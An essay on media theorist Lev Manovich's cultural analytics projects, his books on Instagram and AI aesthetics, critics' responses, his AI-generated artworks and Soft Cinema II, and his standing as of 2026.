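Goddemeyer, Stefaner and colleagues made *On Broadway*, an interactive installation. They divided the 13 miles of Broadway in Manhattan into 713 slices and stacked 13 layers of images and data for each, including Google Street View pictures, taxi rides and household income. The project used 661,809 Instagram photos from 158 days in 2014. They found far more photos, taxi rides and tourists south of 110th Street than north of it. Four small areas, two of them in Times Square, accounted for about 19% of the Instagram photos, more than the whole northern part of the street.

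The team saw a "social media divide" there that was more extreme than the gap in income. Judging by the figures for Times Square, part of this divide must come from visitors, so the number of photos taken on a block is a poor guide to how much its residents post.

*Visual Earth* (2017) covered 270 million images that people shared on Twitter, with their location attached, between September 2011 and June 2014. In its press release, the CUNY Graduate Center (2017) put average growth at 11.8% a month, which would nearly quadruple the number in a year. *Visual Earth* also compared 100 cities, which Manovich, Sergeev and colleagues chose from a list of 500 urban areas with at least a million people. Sharing grew fastest in cities in poor countries, but cities in rich countries still shared far more. This is possible because a city that starts with very few images can double its total by adding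 only a few.

Visual Earth counted images and compared the counts with income, age and geography. The comparison did not depend on what the pictures showed, so Visual Earth is closer to ordinary social science than to the study of van Gogh or manga.

### Two books from the lab's work

Manovich wrote *Instagram and Contemporary Image* and posted it online in parts during 2016, then released the whole book free in 2017. He divides Instagram photos into three types. Casual photos record a moment for friends, much as family snapshots did. Professional photos follow the older rules of good photography. Designed photos look more like pages from a fashionable magazine, carefully arranged with a lot of empty space. He argues more broadly that people use subjects, colours, contrast and filters to build an identity, and that groups form around a shared look. He calls a society in which visual style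 matters this much an "aesthetic society".

The book draws on the lab's Instagram projects, but Manovich told O'Hanian that he would observe something and then write a chapter about it. His types therefore rely a good deal on his own observation. This is not a fault in itself, because whether a photo is casual or carefully staged to look casual depends on what the photographer was doing, which cannot be determined from average brightness.

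*Cultural Analytics* (2020) sums up more than 40 projects, by the Cultural Analytics Lab's count. Manovich argues that "new media" have given way to "more media", meaning that scholars now have to deal with the sheer quantity of culture. He recommends exploring a collection visually before forming a hypothesis, as statisticians often do with numbers. He also wants to describe the full variety of culture, whereas earlier theorists tried to reduce it to a few basic structures.

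Manovich admits that this approach has a serious difficulty, because any pattern captures what a group of works share on some dimensions and ignores how they differ on others. A chart of brightness and saturation reduces a painting to two numbers, which is further than most art historians would go. More measurements help, but somebody still has to choose them, and a flat chart can show only two at a time. The method can reveal variety that a few named styles would hide, but any description of culture it produces still leaves things out.

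In his later essay on semiotics, Manovich wonders whether computational analysis will lose its appeal, as the science-like semiotics of the 1960s did, once people see how much of a work it misses. He adds that nobody has yet explained how art creates meaning or moves people.

### Bishop, Hall and Manovich's answers

Claire Bishop, an art historian who also teaches at the Graduate Center, is his best-known critic. In *Against Digital Art History* (2018), she writes that the field "has a fraught relationship to history and interpretation". She connects its problems to neoliberal metrics, the habit of judging culture and universities by what can be counted. In an earlier version of the essay, on Humanities Futures, she singled out an article by Manovich as a "troubling introduction" to the method. In a written exchange in 2017, she said she had not yet seen a digital humanities project that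 changed her thinking the way conventional scholarship does, and that the projects she knew might be better called cultural analytics.

Bishop's point about interpretation is right about van Gogh. The chart shows that his paintings became lighter, but to explain why, one has to know that he moved to Paris and saw the Impressionists' work. The measurements of *One Piece* did raise a new question, though the researchers had to look at the pages to answer it. Her charge about metrics is weaker. *On Broadway* used counts to draw attention to inequality, and in the second half of her essay she allows that scholars could use computational methods critically on contemporary art.

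Manovich denies that he is trying to replace interpretation. He had already written in *Data Science and Digital Art History* (Manovich 2015), the article Bishop attacked, that data science does not replace other methods in art history. He told O'Hanian that he was adding to the methods of the last 300 years, and compared his charts to showing two slides side by side, a practice associated with the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin. He also thinks that intellectuals dismiss pictures on social media as banal without looking at them. His claim to be adding to older methods answers the fear that computers will push out historians, but only better results could answer Bishop's complaint that the results so far have taught her little.

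The media theorist Gary Hall had examined cultural analytics in *Towards a post-digital humanities* (2013) as part of a "computational turn", in which humanists borrow techniques from computer science. In a shorter piece, *Has Critical Theory Run Out of Time for Data-Driven Scholarship?*, he also objected that much of this work treats computers as mere tools and ignores decades of critical theory.

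Manovich is an odd target for that criticism, since he wrote *Software Takes Command* about the ideas built into programs. His lab also promised to examine the assumptions behind the techniques it borrowed. Selfiecity shows how hard that promise is to keep. Its software scored every smile, and Moscow ranked last, but the scores cannot show whether Muscovites were less cheerful or thought a serious face made a better photograph.

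## Books and art about AI, 2017 to 2026

In 2018, Strelka's press published Manovich's first book on AI, *AI Aesthetics*. His essay *Automating Aesthetics* (Manovich, 2017) had appeared in the art magazine Flash Art a year earlier. While working in New York, Manovich also returned to teach in Moscow, which he had left in 1981. According to his website, he was on the core faculty of Moscow's Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design from 2016 to 2019. From 2020 to 2022 he was a visiting teacher in cultural studies and philosophy at the city's Higher School of Economics.

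### AI Aesthetics

Manovich published *AI Aesthetics* in December 2018, more than three years before the release of Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, so most of the AI in the book chooses or adjusts things that people have made. Manovich (2018) lists four uses of AI: picking items from a large collection, aiming content at particular people, helping someone make or edit a work, and making one without help. For example, a 2017 Huawei phone identified the type of scene in front of it and chose the camera settings before its owner had decided to take a photo. He mainly asks whether pictures, music and clothes will become more alike as software makes more of these choices.

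Manovich gives reasons for both answers. Phones correct photos towards a single idea of good photography, but they also keep adding manual controls, and free apps offer editing tools comparable to professional software. A company can program a recommendation engine to promote what is already popular or to suggest things a person would never have found. Manovich cites a 2010 study of YouTube, which concluded that recommendations made views more diverse in aggregate. Individual viewers could still see less variety. If YouTube steered one person only towards chess and another only towards cooking, the two together might watch a wider range of videos than before, while each watched a narrower one.

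Manovich wanted to measure diversity instead of guessing at it, and the distinctions he draws to do so are the most useful part of the book. He separates the variety designers offer from the variety people wear, since people may buy only a few of the kinds of clothes on offer or combine clothes in ways no designer does. A city can also look uniform compared with the rest of the world and still seem varied to its residents. In Seoul, where most people dress in grey, white and black, a bright outfit stands out, though it would pass unnoticed in many Western cities.

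Manovich does not propose a formula for measuring variety, and a measurement would not show what caused any loss. One study he cites, of 464,411 songs from 1955 to 2010, found that popular music had lost some of its variety in pitch and timbre. Most of that period came before music streaming, so AI recommendations cannot explain most of the loss.

Manovich also distinguishes software that follows explicit rules from software that learns from examples. IBM trained its Watson system on 100 horror films with an emotional label on each scene. Watson then picked scenes for the trailer of the film *Morgan*, and a human editor finished the trailer. A film historian who studied the same 100 films would write down the principles she found, but Watson's training produced no such list. Manovich asks whether people will learn anything about culture from systems like this.

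Manovich thought that satisfying and plausible media about human beings might have to wait for progress towards artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a computer with roughly an adult's knowledge of the world. That expectation is now outdated. Midjourney has nothing like that knowledge, but by 2023 he was using it to generate realistic, if idealized, photographs of Russian high-school students.

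Manovich comes closest to discussing AI risk when he imagines computers designing an entire city and asks whether people could stop the city from regulating their lives in the name of progress. He also asks what purpose humans would have if AI did all the creative work. He leaves both questions open and proposes no regulation.

### Artificial Aesthetics

Manovich began his next book on AI in 2019 with Emanuele Arielli, a philosopher at the IUAV University of Venice. Arielli wrote five of the nine chapters in *Artificial Aesthetics* (Manovich and Arielli, 2024), on subjects such as perception and why people attribute intentions to machines. Manovich wrote the other four, mainly on art and media history. Because the technology was changing quickly, they put each chapter online when it was ready, from December 2021 to September 2024, and edited them all at the end. Manovich began using Midjourney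 almost daily in August 2022, so only his last two chapters draw on regular use of an image generator.

In the first of these, he argues that images have moved from representation to prediction. People drew by hand, then with the help of devices such as the camera lucida, and later recorded light with cameras. Three-dimensional graphics programs simulated light falling on objects that people had modelled. An image generator instead uses a neural network, which its developers train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures until it has learned which visual patterns go with which words. The network then computes a picture that is likely to fit a new description.

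Manovich gives the example of asking Midjourney for "decaying peonies by Caspar David Friedrich", the German Romantic landscape painter. The image had Friedrich's cool colours and dramatic atmosphere, but also kinds of line and symmetrical arrangements that Manovich says Friedrich would never have used. In this example, the word "prediction" describes how the software works better than it describes the finished picture. A weather forecast can turn out to be wrong, but there is no real Friedrich painting of these peonies to compare with the result.

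Manovich has compared the importance of generative AI with that of linear perspective and photography. In *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI* (Grba, 2024), Dejan Grba of the University of the Arts in Belgrade uses this comparison as an example of enthusiasm that suits the AI industry, whether or not the enthusiasts intend it. He objects that image generators recycle artists' earlier choices, amplify clichés, and let companies decide what an artwork may show. He is right that nobody can yet judge a revolution on the scale of perspective, which took centuries to unfold. But he groups Manovich with writers who promise a renaissance of limitless possibilities, even though Manovich also complains about clichés. Manovich has kept to the comparison with photography, and *Seven Arguments about AI Images and Generative Media* (Manovich, 2026) again calls AI images a major new stage in visual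 culture.

Manovich next argues that artists repeatedly make new art from images that have recently accumulated around them. Picasso and Braque pasted pieces of newspaper into their pictures when the illustrated press was growing. Postmodern artists quoted older art once slide libraries and illustrated textbooks had made it easy to find. In 1998, Mark Napier's *Shredder* cut up web pages. Manovich and Arielli's book describes a recent case, Lev Pereulkov's series *Artificial Experiments 1–10* (2023). Pereulkov used 40 paintings by unofficial Soviet artists such as Ilya Kabakov to further train Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose model others can download and modify. He wrote his own description of each painting, with phrases such as "thick strokes" and "red lighting". The new pictures resemble the artists' work without closely repeating any of it.

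Manovich calls this "database art", a term he first used in 1998. The term fits Pereulkov's 40 paintings, a collection of separate items that he chose and could have changed. It fits the trained model less well, because nobody can remove a single Kabakov from it. Manovich earlier defined the database as what the artist starts with, and training turns it into something else.

Manovich also argues that image generators continue a practice of taking pictures apart and recombining the parts. Computer graphics researchers wrote separate programs for shape, material, light and movement, and Photoshop combined the effects of many crafts in one program. Now a user can name several artists or techniques in one request. When he asked for a "painting by Malevich and Bosch", Midjourney combined abstract shapes like Malevich's with small figures like Hieronymus Bosch's, correctly sized for the perspective.

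His own tests complicate this argument. He asked Midjourney 148 times for an empty landscape with a road and electric poles, each time adding a different photographer's name. Some names did not change the style. Others changed the contents as well as the style, and people appeared in the landscape because the photographer was known for pictures of people. He concluded that, for some artists, style and subject cannot be separated. If so, an image generator, unlike a graphics program, does not have a set of cleanly separated parts to recombine.

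### Averages and limits

In these chapters Manovich also returns to the question of diversity from 2018, and he is now more worried. He writes that image generators often produce something more stereotyped than the user wanted, because training preserves common patterns and loses rare ones. He explains this with averages. The sets 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 8, 8, 8 both have a mean of 4, though neither contains a 4, and the mean does not show which set it came from. By contrast, a nineteenth-century novelist like Balzac could present a character as a social type and still give him individual details.

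The comparison is too strong, since a generator that produced averages would draw the same blurred face every time. But Manovich had seen the problem in practice in autumn 2022, when he asked Stable Diffusion for a new version of a pen drawing he had made in 1981 and the result contained more generic objects. He admits that extra training on his drawings might help, and Pereulkov's series suggests that it would. He also says that the tools improved between 2022 and 2024, so his test applies to an early stage of the technology.

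Manovich is less interested in whether AI can be creative. He argues that the idea that creativity belongs especially to art dates from the Romantic period, and that the ancient Greeks used one word, *techne*, for painting, medicine and shoemaking. He thinks popular ideas about art distort how people judge AI. In 2021 he helped a data science laboratory in Daejeon, South Korea, test people without art training. An AI model had made all the pictures in the test, but the participants mostly credited detailed, realistic ones to humans and simple abstract ones to AI.

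### Generated pictures and Soft Cinema II

Manovich has been making pictures with AI since 2022. Streaming Museum's 2025 page on *Artificial Aesthetics* dates two series to that year, *Library of Unwritten Manuscripts* and *Terra Sovietica*. In this period he asked an AI for a giant airport in Siberia "made from water and ice", as Bosch might have painted it on a wooden panel. For *Drawing Rooms*, begun in 2023, he generated pictures of young artists in large studios and edited them in the photo program Lightroom. Lines and half-recognizable shapes cover the walls, floors and sometimes ceilings, and it is hard to tell whether they belong to the drawings or the room. Manovich calls them fragments of fragments, because they come from patterns spread across millions of pictures rather than from any one broken object.

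Manovich's *Selected Art Projects & Exhibitions* lists two solo exhibitions from around this time. *Memory Draw* ran in Seoul from 20 December 2023 to 16 February 2024, and *Unreliable Memories* was held at an arts centre in Évora, Portugal, in 2024. The Seoul catalogue shows the new digital images beside works on paper from 1981 to 1986.

His advice to other artists is hard to reconcile with his own use of AI. In "A Letter to a Young Artist", part of his last chapter in Manovich and Arielli's book, he says that AI can work in every style while a human cannot, so artists should make the most of their limits. He tells them to dig like moles in one small spot, and to worry that AI may find the tunnel at any moment. He calls the idea of "human artists making art with AI tools" meaningless, but ends the chapter with one of his own Midjourney pictures.

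Manovich uses AI differently in *Soft Cinema II*. Like the original *Soft Cinema*, the program edits films from a database, but it can now play web code as part of a film, alongside video, photographs and sound. Manovich posted a clip from the new version on 6 October 2026, as Killscreen reported in *Lev Manovich Details Soft Cinema II, Shares Clip* (2026). The clip shows abstract animations that he coded with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and has 20 controls that viewers can adjust while it plays.

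Manovich wrote in the caption that the program "uses explicit algorithms rather than black-box AI models". An explicit algorithm is a set of instructions that somebody can read. If a film cuts from one dark clip to another, a programmer can find the line of code that required the match and change it. An AI model's choices depend on a huge number of values set during training, and usually no single value explains a choice. Claude helped write the animations, but they are ordinary code, and the program that arranges them into a film follows written rules.

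A person can read such rules and still not foresee their combined effect. Killscreen reports that the program has 113 parameters. If each had only two settings, there would be more than 10³⁴ combinations. Manovich has not released the program and says he wants to simplify it first.

### Seven worlds of digital art

In a 2026 essay for the online magazine Right Click Save, Manovich sorts digital art by who values it and why, instead of by the technology behind it. He takes the approach from the sociologist Howard Becker's *Art Worlds* (1982) and describes seven overlapping art worlds.

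| World | Example | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Historical digital art | Vera Molnar | Historical influence |
| Contemporary art | Hito Steyerl | A position that critics can discuss |
| Festivals and research labs | Casey Reas | Technical innovation |
| Code art, often sold on a blockchain | Tyler Hobbs | Price and provenance |
| Online platforms | Illustrators on ArtStation | Visible craft |
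| Immersive spectacle | teamLab | Scale |
| Commissioned media | The design studio Buck | Meeting the client's brief |

The same work can mean different things in different worlds. Refik Anadol's huge data animations count as spectacle in a dedicated venue and as contemporary art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Manovich describes ten routes by which artists and works cross from one world to another. Five lead into contemporary art, and none leads out. He thinks most artists still work in only one world.

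Manovich groups AI images with fan art and illustration in the world of online platforms, rather than giving them a world of their own. Audience numbers and rankings decide what succeeds there. By his test, a *Drawing Rooms* picture belongs to that world when he posts it on Instagram, but may belong to another when a gallery shows it.

Manovich calls his scheme "one map, not the map". A reader objected in the comments that it has no clear place for the many artists who sell work on a blockchain without writing programs. Another reader replied that artists who sell their work the same way do not necessarily share standards. This reply is consistent with Manovich's method, but the reader did not say whose standards apply to these artists.

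### His standing in 2026

In June 2026, Manovich's website gave his title as Presidential Professor at the CUNY Graduate Center. It listed 17 books, 235 articles, 49,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 64, which means that 64 of his publications have at least 64 citations each.

His count of reprints is less reliable. The site listed 850 in November 2025 but only 460 in June 2026. A total of past reprints cannot fall, so he must have corrected the number or changed what he counts. The June page also lists the reprints as being in 40 languages in one place and 45 in another.

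According to the site, he played a key role in establishing four research fields: new media studies from 1991, software studies from 2001, cultural analytics from 2007 and AI media theory from 2017. Other scholars' work gives some support to the first three claims. N. Katherine Hayles wrote a well-known reply to his theory of the database, and Noah Wardrip-Fruin founded the software studies lab with him. Even Claire Bishop, who dislikes much of the work, has used "cultural analytics" as the name for a kind of research. This is good evidence of his influence, but it doesn't establish how much of each field would exist without him.

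The claim about AI has less support. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) discusses both of his AI books, but alongside work by other scholars, including Boden and Edmonds's study of computer art. It also notes that two of these scholars, Thon and Wilde, think AI aesthetics has no dominant definition yet. The paper uses the term differently, to mean using AI to study aesthetic questions, for example by predicting how people will rate a picture.
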